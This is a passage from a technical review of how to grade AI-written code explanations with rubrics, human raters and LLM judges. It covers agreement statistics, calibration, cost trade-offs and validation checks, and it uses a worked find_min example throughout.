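The exam gave students a template to fill in, so most answers resembled the model solution, which the judges could also see. The algorithm problems allowed more varied solutions. To check whether two words are anagrams, for instance, a student can count the letters or sort them, and the specific rubric gives separate marks for each approach. With a general criterion such as "correctness", the judge has to work out which approaches are valid and how to mark each one.

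The gain from question-specific rubrics is probably smaller than it looks, because the human markers used the same rubrics as the judge. Explanations also vary in a different way from solutions, because existing code has only one behaviour to describe.

The marks also depended heavily on how the judge was given the rubric. On the 35-mark exam, they were about 3 too high on average when the judge got the whole rubric in one prompt, and 11.5 too low when it got one rubric point at a time, even though it was instructed to mark liberally. SWE Atlas's judge also grades items one at a time, and every item must pass, so a judge that is too strict on a single item fails the whole answer.

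Yang and colleagues graded the same models' explanations with SWE-QA's five general scales and with checklists, five times each. The standard deviation of a model's average score was 2.9 to 3.5 percentage points with the scales and 1.5 to 2.4 with the checklists. With the scales, one explanation scored 50% in one run and 90% in another, because the judge treated an extra claim first as a contradiction and then as a useful addition.

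Their checklists have one to four factual items worth 9 points in total, and a tenth point for clarity. That weighting seems sensible for codebases. GPT-5.2 earned 85% of the clarity points but only 60% of the factual ones, so a rubric that weighted the two equally would have made its explanations look better than they were.

A general scale can still catch errors that a checklist doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues give their judge a list of key points for each question, but they also ask it to score the correctness of the factual claims from 0 to 5. An answer that invents a setting can lose points on that score even if no checklist item mentions the setting.

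### Requirements that build on each other

Rubrics can also add criteria as explanations get deeper. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) defines three types of explanation, each of which includes everything in the one before. A commentary needs an action and a reason. A justification adds evidence, and an argument adds signs that the writer wants to persuade, such as emotional appeals and qualifiers.

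A commentary on `find_min` might be "It returns a position, because `best` only holds positions." Adding "For 4, 2, 7 it returns 1, not 2" makes it a justification. Adding "So it should be called `find_min_index`" makes it an argument.

Each type also has to meet quality standards. The scorer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the action and reason are present. A commentary must then meet standards for grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. A justification must also give plausible evidence, and an argument must take a clear position. Scoring stops at the first level the explanation fails.

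Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried this on explanations of answers to commonsense, logic, reading and essay-marking questions, but not on explanations of code. Two people's agreement was 0.86 on the type and 0.88 on the details, but the measure was designed for this rubric, so the figures aren't comparable with kappa. When a language model's explanation was bad, it was nearly always because it wasn't concise.

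Adding evidence for deeper questions works well for code, where the evidence can be a line number or a test result. The order of the checks is less suitable, because a wordy explanation fails on conciseness before anyone looks at its evidence. "Plausible" is also too weak a standard when the scorer can run the program. "Returns the smallest value in a list" is a plausible description of a function called `find_min`, even if the function actually returns something else.

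### Three rubrics for the same mistake

Suppose a module for comparing shops contains `find_min` and this function:

```python
def cheapest(shops, prices):
    return shops[find_min(prices)]
```

An explanation can mistake a position for a value whether it covers one line, `find_min`, or the module. These rubrics are for documentation, where a caller needs to know about ties and empty lists.

| Explanation | Rubric item | Met? |
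|---|---|---|
| Of `best = i`: "Stores the smallest value found so far." | `best` receives a position. | No |
| | If the question is why: the element there is the smallest so far. | Roughly |
| Of `find_min`: "Returns the smallest value in a list." | The function returns a position. | No |
| | The element at that position is the smallest. | No |
| | If several elements tie, it returns the first one's position. | No |
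| | For an empty list it returns 0. | No |
| | Negative: it returns the element itself. | Present, so it fails |
| Of the module: "Gets the lowest price from `find_min` and returns the shop that charges it." | `cheapest` returns the shop with the lowest price. | Yes |
| | It uses a position in `prices` to pick from `shops`, so the two lists must be in the same order. | No |
| | If prices tie, the shop listed first wins. | No |
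| | If `prices` is empty and `shops` isn't, it returns the first shop without an error. | No |
| | Negative: `find_min` returns a price. | Present, so it fails |

An explanation of the single line can be rejected for failing the first item alone. For the function, the items on ties and the empty list shouldn't decide a student's mark, because the purpose statement would fail both. The simplest approach is to record those two items separately and count them or not depending on what the grade is for.

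The module explanation is the most dangerous of the three because it gets the overall result right. A rater with a general five-point scale could easily give it a 4. But a developer who believed it might sort `prices` before calling `cheapest`, thinking their order doesn't matter. The smallest price would then always be in position 0, and the function would return the first shop every time.

The empty list also has a different effect here. `cheapest` looks up the position in a different list, so if the prices fail to load, the program recommends a shop instead of raising an error. Whether that can happen depends on the code that loads the prices, so only someone who has read that code can decide whether the item belongs in the rubric.

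### What changes when raters share a rubric

Writing such items takes effort, but a Google study of bug fixes suggests that even experienced raters need them. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers judged whether 52 patches (proposed changes to code) for five bugs were valid fixes. All the patches passed the test that had exposed the bug. Each rater first wrote a rubric for each bug. The published version reports a Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of only 0.307.

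Then each rater judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric. Pairs of raters using the same rubric had kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. When a single rater used two different rubrics, the kappa between their two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. At least for these five bugs, changing the rubric affected the verdicts more than changing the rater did.

The three raters next agreed on a template that covered the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new people using the resulting rubrics reached an agreement of 0.66, much higher than the earlier 0.307, though the raters had changed as well as the rubrics. An error in a shared rubric can also lead people to agree on something false.

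A good rubric doesn't remove all disagreement either. On a larger set of 115 patches, three raters with reviewed rubrics still disagreed on 34. In 15 of those cases someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, and in 8 the rubric was unclear. Both problems could also occur when grading explanations. Raters seem more likely to overlook an item as the checklist gets longer.

### Rubrics that a model drafts

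A rubric for every question is expensive. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of questions about real code, took an average of 12 person-hours per question, or $720 at the $60 an hour that Haque and colleagues paid programmers. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues had an AI agent write rubrics for patches at a median cost of 25 cents.

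They set the number of criteria *N* from the number of lines *L* that the accepted fix had changed:

$$N=\min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8+\frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

A 7-line fix gets 9 criteria and a 120-line fix gets 18. The exact rule for setting the number of criteria may not matter much. In a comparison of three rules on tasks from one project, a patch that passed its tests outscored one that failed about 75% of the time, whether the rule produced an average of 10, 12 or 23 criteria.

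Nobody edited these rubrics, which led to two problems. Only 59 of the 500 fixes that the projects had accepted met every criterion, so requiring every item to pass would have rejected the other 88%. Scores also depended on which draft of the rubric the judge used. When Gerek and colleagues had the agent write a new rubric for the same task, scores varied four times as much as when the judge rescored the patches with the same rubric. Anyone comparing two assistants should therefore choose one rubric beforehand and use it for both.

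Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 bugs from the bug report and the correct fix, then measured how much people edited them. People changed 44 of the drafts. For half of the drafts, the edits amounted to 14% of the draft's length or less. Editors deleted text from 39 drafts and added text to only 3. Most deletions removed requirements that a correct fix didn't have to meet, and ten drafts required details too specific to the known fix.

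The judge's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.38 with the unedited draft rubrics, no better than the 0.39 it reached with only the correct fix and no rubric. It was 0.57 with the edited rubrics, but the human raters had used those rubrics too, so this comparison has the same bias as Pathak and colleagues'.

Working back from the published rates shows where the improvement came from:

| Rubric | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
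|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 15 | 19 |
| After human editing | 3 | 22 |

Editing saved 12 good patches from rejection but let through 3 more bad ones. That is worthwhile when measuring how often a repair program succeeds. It doesn't help a team mainly worried about false explanations reaching readers, because the false acceptance rate rose from 27% to 31%.

Deleting excess requirements can't make a judge notice more mistakes. To write items that help with this, an editor has to know which mistakes to expect, and a correct reference answer doesn't contain them. *RubberDuckBench* revised its rubrics against a sample of actual model answers and deducted more points for invented facts than for omissions. For `find_min`, a few sample answers might well include "Returns the smallest value in a list", and the editor could then add the negative item that penalizes it.

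## Dividing the scoring between people and a model

A professional programmer takes about a minute to score a short code summary, which costs about a dollar at the rates Haque and colleagues paid. A language model does it for a few cents, but its scores aren't reliable enough to use alone. A team with a limited budget can replace one of several human raters with a model, use the model's grades only for explanations where its confidence is high, or have the model grade everything and use a sample of human scores to correct the average.

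### What a score costs

In *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 GPT-4 judgments on general tasks cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Stronger models cost more, and so do methods that call a model several times. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of the cost.

Suppose a team has 2,000 summaries to score. Three raters would need 100 hours in total and cost $6,000, while an LLM judge would cost $40 at 2 cents per summary, about what Robinson and Kummerfeld paid. People would still have to write the rubric, score a calibration set (a sample that both people and the judge score) and read some of the judge's output. If three people score 200 summaries for calibration, that takes 10 hours and costs $600, fifteen times the cost of running the judge on all 2,000. Explanations of whole codebases need far more human work, since each question needs its own rubric.

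No study seems to have timed all the human work an LLM judge requires, so the published prices per judgment understate the real cost. This team would save $60 by using 20 fewer calibration summaries, but only $20 by halving the price of the model.

### Replacing one rater out of three

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on ten rating tasks from five earlier studies. Four of the tasks used 420 code summaries from Haque and colleagues' study, each rated by three programmers. The models got nearly the same instructions as the programmers, plus a few examples with answers. They rated agreement with statements that a summary was accurate, contained all the important information, contained only necessary information, and was similar to another summary of the same function.

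The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of raters for seven of the tasks. The models are the three best, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| What they rated | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Summary: all the important information | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Summary: only necessary information | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
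| Summary: similarity to another summary | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Whether a variable's name fits its value | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Whether a requirement states a cause | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Whether a code change fixes a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The other three tasks concerned pairs of functions that do similar things, and there the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

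The comparison is fair to the human raters because it measures how well both people and models agree with individual people, not with a pooled label. On accuracy, a model agreed with a programmer slightly more than another programmer did. But the programmers agreed with each other much less than Crupi and colleagues' raters did, so this standard was easy to meet.

Ahmed and colleagues then replaced one of the three human ratings with GPT-4's and recalculated alpha. They could do this on every summary without a statistically significant change for the first three qualities in the table, but on only half of the summaries for similarity. GPT-4 could therefore replace a third of the human ratings on most questions and a sixth on similarity. At a dollar per rating, a third of the 1,260 ratings would cost $420.

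This test shows whether a model disturbs the agreement among raters, not whether its ratings are right. In one of the paper's examples of agreement, all three programmers and GPT-4 strongly agreed that a model's summary of the Java method `pluginRegistryContains` was accurate. The summary was "checks if the plugin contains the given plugin name", but the method searches a registry of plugins, not a plugin, and returns true if one of them has the given name. The raters may have guessed what the summary meant from the method's name. Replacing any of them with GPT-4 would not have corrected the mistake.

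Replacing two of the three human raters with models would weaken the evidence but raise alpha, because models agree closely with each other. Ahmed and colleagues warn against it for this reason.

### Agreement between models as a guide

Agreement between models may help show which tasks they can do, and measuring it needs almost no human work. Across the ten tasks, agreement between models had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with agreement between models and people. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a team can safely let a model replace one rater on every item if alpha between strong models is above 0.5.

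The rule works well as a warning. On the code changes, the models agreed with one another at only 0.12, compared with 0.80 for people, so a team could have seen that the models were unsuited to the task without any human ratings.

High agreement between models is much weaker evidence that they are suitable. Without the two tasks on which the models disagreed most, the correlation falls to about 0.42 over the other eight, which could easily be chance. The models agreed with each other about equally well on all four questions about summaries, but their agreement with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. The rule also fails on similarity, one of the tasks it is based on. The models' agreement there was 0.68, well above the cutoff, yet GPT-4 could replace a rater on only half of those summaries. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as the juries of near-identical models did.

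### Sending people the uncertain cases

A model may be reliable on some items even if it is unreliable on the task as a whole. Ahmed and colleagues measured GPT-4's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer. Although GPT-4 agreed poorly with people overall, it could replace one human rating per item on the half of the code changes where it was most confident. But even the most confident tenth of its answers sometimes contradicted the majority of raters. The researchers concluded that at least one person should still rate each item.

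Routing goes further and lets the model's grade stand alone when its confidence is above a threshold. People grade everything else. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the threshold so that the result comes with a guarantee:

1. People score a calibration set, usually 500 items in their experiments. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
2. The team chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the risk it will accept of missing that target, such as 10%.
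3. A program starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. From this count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
4. The program lowers the threshold in small steps and stops before the upper limit goes above 10%.

In symbols, with threshold λ, a tolerated disagreement of α and a risk of δ, the guarantee is that

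$$P(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid\text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose 100 calibration items are above the threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them, the upper limit is 9.1%, and the program can keep lowering the threshold. If it disagrees on 6, the limit is 10.3%, and the program has to stop. A team therefore needs to see about 95% agreement before it can promise 90%. Jung and colleagues also tried a simpler method without this margin, choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was below 10%. With GPT-4 as the judge of text summaries, this method met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 90.8% for the full procedure with several judges.

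The judge can keep more items when its confidence predicts agreement well. GPT-4 was overconfident, whether the researchers used its answer probabilities or asked it how sure it was. They cut the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to about 10 by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the probabilities. To save money, they also started with a small model and passed an item to a stronger one only when the small one was unsure.

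With a target of 90%, the models decided 56% of the comparisons between text summaries. If code summaries behaved the same way, a team with 2,000 of them would have people score 500 for calibration and 44% of the other 1,500, for a total of 1,160. That would save 42% of the human work on the first batch and more on later batches that can reuse the threshold. The remaining cases may need extra raters, because on chat replies, people agreed less with each other about the cases the models had left undecided.

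#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of material that the judge will grade. Jung and colleagues did find that the threshold still worked when the chat replies in the calibration set came from different models than the replies being graded, which is encouraging for a team that changes its coding assistant. But this is little evidence that a threshold set on short functions would work for explanations of whole codebases.

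A more serious problem for code explanations is that a judge can agree with human graders overall and still accept wrong explanations. If about 7.5% of explanations were wrong, which was the rate of invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' data, a judge that confidently passed everything would meet a 90% agreement target.

A team that wants to keep wrong explanations out could apply the same calculation to those explanations alone and limit the share that the judge confidently passes. To show with 90% confidence that this share is at most 10%, the team would need at least 22 wrong explanations in the calibration set, with none confidently passed by the judge. If 7.5% of explanations are wrong, people would have to score about 290 explanations to find 22 wrong ones.

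### Correcting the average with a human sample

A team comparing two assistants may need only the share of explanations that each assistant gets right, rather than a reliable grade for each explanation. The judge can then grade every explanation, and people can score a random sample to measure how far off the judge is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the statistics for predictions of any kind.

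Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 explanations. On another 200, which people also score, it passes 82% and they pass 70%:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 136 | 28 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 32 |

The judge is 12 points too generous on the 200, so the method subtracts 12 points from its rate on the 2,000:

$$\hat\theta=0.80-(0.82-0.70)=0.68$$

The standard error has one part for each sample. The judge's verdicts on the 2,000 vary by 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. On the 200, the difference between judge and people is 1 for the 14% that only the judge passed, −1 for the 2% that only people passed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456. So

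$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{2000}+\frac{0.1456}{200}}\approx0.028$$

The 200 human scores alone would give 70% with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or about 0.032.

The gain from using the judge is small. Without it, people would have to score about 260 explanations instead of 200 to get down to 0.028. At a dollar per score, the 60 extra scores would cost $60, while the judge's 2,200 judgments cost $44 at 2 cents each. With three raters per explanation, the extra scores would cost $180, and the judge would save more money.

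A tuned version of the method does slightly better by trusting the judge only in part. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it for this situation as

$$\hat\theta=0.70+\lambda\,(0.80-0.82)$$

where λ = 1 gives the 68% above and λ = 0 ignores the judge. (This λ has nothing to do with the threshold for routing.) The best value here is about 0.65, which gives 68.7% with a standard error of 0.027.

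The method works even with a bad judge, which only makes the estimate less precise. But both samples must be drawn at random from the same pool of explanations, and the team must not have used the 200 to improve the judge's prompt. The cases that routing sends to people aren't a random sample, because they are the ones the judge was unsure about. A team that uses both methods must therefore also have people score some of the explanations the judge was confident about.

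The correction also treats the human scores as the truth, so any mistakes the raters make stay in the corrected rate.

### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer a correction from 1978 that medical researchers use for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs two figures from the calibration set: the share of right explanations that the judge passes, $q_1$, and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, $q_0$. If $\hat p$ is the judge's overall pass rate, then

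$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, the judge passes 136 of the 140 right explanations (0.971) and rejects 32 of the 60 wrong ones (0.533). The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.533 − 1) / (0.533 + 0.971 − 1), or 66%.

Lee and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.050, which is worse than using the 200 human scores alone. The error is this large because the denominator is only about 0.5, and dividing by it roughly doubles every error in the numerator. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong explanations, this correction can beat human scores alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it does so when between 17% and 83% of the explanations are right. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on comparisons of chatbot replies was good enough.

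The older correction allows the calibration set to contain a different share of wrong explanations from the material the judge will grade. Suppose the team had deliberately collected 100 right and 100 wrong explanations so that it could study the wrong ones, which are rare. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 72% of this set and people would pass 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 22-point difference from 80%, giving 58%. The older correction, which uses the error rates, would still give 66%.

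Correcting the judge's scores for its error rates works only if those rates stay the same, and they may change when the judge grades a different assistant. Suppose two assistants are each right 66% of the time, but the judge passes 47% of the first assistant's wrong explanations and 60% of the second's, because the second pads them with convincing detail. If the team measures the error rates on the first assistant and reuses them for the second, it will report about 75% for the second and wrongly conclude that it is 9 points better.

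Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On biology questions, Mistral Large was a poor judge of Gemma 3's answers, where the denominator of the formula was 0.09, and a better judge of Qwen 2.5's, where it was 0.38. In one comparison, reusing the error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model at first, which gives up much of the saving from reuse.

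### How much human scoring a judge can save

More judge verdicts can't make up indefinitely for a small human sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for pass-or-fail grades. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, no unbiased correction can make the human scores worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

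times their number, however many explanations the judge grades. In the example ρ is about 0.60, so the factor is 1.57. The 200 human scores could never be worth more than about 314, even with a million verdicts from the judge.

Their main result is that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the assistant it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human scores. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 84% of explanations and only 70% of the explanations are right. If 95% of the assistant's explanations were right, every judge with an accuracy between 50% and 95% would meet it.

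A highly accurate judge may not save any human scoring. Suppose 90% of an assistant's explanations are right. One judge rejects all the wrong ones, along with right ones that make up 10% of the total, and another passes everything. Both judges are right 90% of the time, but 200 human scores could be worth up to 360 with the first judge and only 200 with the second, because passing everything gives no information about which explanations are wrong.

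In practice, savings are usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. It was above 2 only when strong models graded a much weaker one. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference rarely found a gain of more than 50%. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little, but the factor was still below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

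The limit applies to unbiased estimates of an average from random samples. Routing can save more human work because it allows some of the judge's confident grades to be wrong.

A judge can also save more if checking an answer is easier than writing one. If it makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises from 2 to 4. This may be realistic for some explanations of code. A judge that can run `find_min` on the list 4, 2, 7 will get 1, which rules out "returns the smallest value" without a careful reading of the loop. Running the function can't test an explanation of why a developer wrote it that way, so the judge has to work out the reason much as the assistant did.

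## Checks to run before relying on an automated grader

Studies that use an LLM judge often check it against human scores, but the checks vary a lot. For *Beyond Code Snippets*, two engineers scored 30 randomly chosen answers to questions about Java projects. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, annotated 200 problems from CODAL, a test of code quality. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, had three people score 450 code completions. All three studies then used their judge, but none reports how often it passes a wrong answer.

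A team that wants to rely on a judge for code explanations could do the following:

1. Read about 20 explanations, write the rubric, and measure how well people agree when they use it. If they don't agree with each other, nobody can tell whether a judge agrees with them.
2. Write down which score counts as a pass and which error rates the judge must stay below. A team that decides this afterwards can choose limits that the judge happens to meet.
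3. Draw a calibration set that covers every level of complexity and contains enough wrong explanations. Wrong explanations are usually rare, so a small random sample says little about the false acceptance rate.
4. Have at least three people score it without seeing the judge's scores, one another's scores or the name of the assistant. Otherwise their scores aren't independent evidence.
5. Tune the judge's prompt on one part of the set and test it once on the rest.
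6. Report each criterion separately, next to the matched human baseline. A good result on one criterion can hide a bad one on another.
7. Alter some explanations and see whether the scores move as they should. This can show what the judge is reacting to.
8. Repeat the checks when the judge, the assistant or the code changes.

### People change the rubric while they use it

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) shows why the rubric needs a trial run. Nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a model's short descriptions of people and things mentioned in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria and has the user mark outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, it then picks the check, either code or a prompt for an LLM judge, that best matches those marks.

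As the participants graded, they redefined some criteria and added or dropped others, a change termed criteria drift in the study. Several also wanted to go back and change earlier grades. Two participants graded 5 to 10 outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful. One of them discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions. A participant who had started with the criteria later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

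Nine people are a small sample, but the same thing could easily happen with `find_min`. A rater might pass ten explanations that state the purpose, then read one that mentions the result for an empty list and start to expect this from the others. The first ten scores would then follow a different rubric from the rest. The simplest remedy is to revise the rubric after the practice explanations, leave those explanations out of the calibration set, and rescore everything if the rubric changes again.

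Three participants also found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single thumbs up or down, and wanted to mark each criterion separately.

If human agreement is still very low after the trial run, testing a judge makes little sense. Omar and colleagues recommend their replacement test only when alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when agreement was lower.

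### How many explanations people need to score

Suppose the judge rejects all 60 wrong explanations in the test. It may have been lucky. If its true false acceptance rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all 60 is $(1-p)^{60}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx0.049$$

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is at most about 5%. A handy approximation for a test with no misses is 3 divided by the number of wrong explanations. The limit rises quickly when the judge misses a few:

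| Wrong explanations in the test | None missed | One missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 34% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

These limits apply to the test as a whole. If the 60 wrong explanations are spread evenly over four levels of complexity, each level has only 15, and the limit for a level is 18% even if the grader catches all 15. A team that needs a limit of 5% at every level needs 60 wrong explanations per level.

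Finding wrong explanations is expensive. If 7.5% of explanations are wrong, as in Jain and colleagues' data, people have to read about 800 to find 60. At a dollar per score, having three raters score all 800 would cost $2,400. It is cheaper to have one person screen all 800 for $800, then pay three others a total of $360 to score the 60 that look wrong and 60 that look right. The screener will miss some of the most convincing errors, so the test will be a little too easy. Running the code on a few inputs would catch some of the errors the screener misses. The team shouldn't let the judge do the screening, because the errors it misses would then never reach the test.

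Agreement figures need large samples too. Suppose a person and a judge agree on 90% of 30 explanations, half of them right and half wrong. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.80,\qquad SE\approx\frac{\sqrt{0.90\times0.10/30}}{0.50}\approx0.11$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1, so the agreement could be anything from moderate to perfect. With 450 explanations, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.86.

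*Beyond Code Snippets* compared its judge with two engineers on 30 answers, too few to show whether the judge is slightly better or slightly worse than an engineer. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.77 with one engineer and 0.87 with the other, and the engineers' kappa with each other was 0.78, so the judge appeared to agree with the engineers about as well as they agreed with each other. However, a related measure covering all three raters was 0.82, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.90, which is too wide to settle small differences. A sample of this size also contains few errors. If 7.5% of explanations are wrong, a random sample of 30 contains about two wrong ones on average, and one such sample in ten contains none.

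### Tuning on one part and testing on another

If a team tests several prompts on the same explanations and reports the best one, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose the team accepts a judge that misses at most 3 of 60 wrong explanations. A judge that misses 10% of wrong explanations in the long run has a 14% chance of passing. If the team tries five prompts that are all this bad, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 52%. In practice the errors would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 14%.

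Kumarappan and colleagues avoided this problem. They tuned their judge's prompt on 10,000 code completions, using records of whether developers had accepted, edited or rejected each one. They then tested it on 450 others, 75 in each of six programming languages. They chose these to cover different models, tasks and score ranges. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the average of three people's scores. Sampling across score ranges probably raised this figure, as the wide range of quality did for CodeRPE. The completions were also mostly code, with some comments, so the study is more useful as an example of the procedure than as a guide to the correlation a team should expect on explanations.

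Elaborate tuning of the judge may not be worth the effort. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up a judge on essays, biology tasks and replies to harmful requests. Giving the judge a single written rubric worked best. Automatic prompt optimisation did worse, and often fitted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples used for tuning. None of the tasks involved code, but it seems sensible to start with the rubric the raters use and to tune only on explanations that people have scored.

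#### Choosing the measure in advance

The CODAL study shows how much a result can depend on the definition of agreement. The judges gave scores from 1 to 10, and Sivapiran and Uddin counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by no more than a set number of points:

| Largest difference that counts as agreement | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
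| 2 points | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 points | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The figures are weighted kappas measuring agreement with what seems to have been a single human annotator. When scores within 3 points of each other counted as agreement, GPT-3.5-turbo's raw agreement was 85%, but two people picking scores at random would agree 58% of the time. This tolerance counts a 5 and an 8 as agreement, although most pass marks would fall between them, and it hides most of the difference between the judges. A team that plans to pass explanations scoring 7 or more would learn more from a kappa calculated on its pass-or-fail decisions.

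The study gives no separate agreement figure for code explanation, which was one of the five qualities it covered and made up 40 of its 200 problems. A separate figure is needed because a judge's agreement with people can differ sharply between criteria, as it did for code summaries.

### The alternative annotator test

The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a person. It needs at least three raters and works like this:

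1. Leave out one rater. For each explanation, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the left-out rater matches them. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of explanations on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
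3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The authors suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. With three raters, it has to win against two.

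Suppose two raters fail the explanation "Returns the smallest value in a list", a third passes it, and the judge fails it. When the third rater is left out, the judge matches both of the others and the third rater matches neither, so the judge is closer. When the first rater is left out, the judge and that rater tie because they gave the same verdict.

When ε was 0.2, most of the judges that could pass did so with fewer than 100 items, but they typically needed 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1.

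The ties cause trouble when wrong explanations are rare. Suppose 8 of 100 explanations are wrong, and three expert raters grade all 100 correctly. A judge that passes everything ties with each rater on 92 explanations and loses on 8, so $\rho^f$ is 0.92 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The gap of 0.08 is below an allowance of 0.2 by a statistically significant margin (t = −4.4), so the judge beats all three raters without reading any of the explanations. If half of the explanations were wrong, the gap would be 0.5 and the judge would fail.

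The paper's own data include a similar case, in which people gave 89% of news summaries a 5 for consistency. Most models failed the test on this criterion, but a small Mistral model passed, apparently because it also gave mostly 5s. Its scores on the whole dataset had only a 0.12 correlation with people's. The paper suggests giving rare labels more weight. Including many wrong explanations in the calibration set also helps.

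Omar and colleagues' later version of the test is less vulnerable because it uses alpha, which corrects for chance. In the example with 8 wrong explanations, replacing one expert with the judge that passes everything would lower alpha from 1 to 0.47, so the judge would fail the test. In their simulations, judges more accurate than people passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

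### Altering an explanation to see whether its score moves

Both tests compare the judge with people, so neither shows why the judge gave a score. A judge that detects wrong explanations by their clumsy wording could pass either test and still accept a wrong explanation that is well written. A team can find out what affects the score by changing one thing in an explanation at a time. For example, it could start with this explanation of `find_min`: "Returns the index of the smallest element in a list. If several elements tie, it returns the first one's index. For an empty list it returns 0."

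| What changes | Alteration | What the content adequacy score should do |
|---|---|---|
| A central fact | "the index of the smallest element" becomes "the smallest element" | Fall below the pass mark |
| A detail | "the first one's index" becomes "the last one's index" | Fall |
| The wording | "index" becomes "position" | Stay the same |
| The length | Repeat each fact in other words | Stay the same, while conciseness falls |
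| The order | Put the sentence about empty lists first | Stay the same |
| The code | `<` becomes `>`, with the explanation unchanged | Fall below the pass mark |
| The name | `find_min` becomes `f` in the code | Stay the same |

The last two rows test whether the judge reads the code. After the change from `<` to `>`, the function finds the largest element but is still called `find_min`, so a judge that relies on the name will keep passing the explanation.

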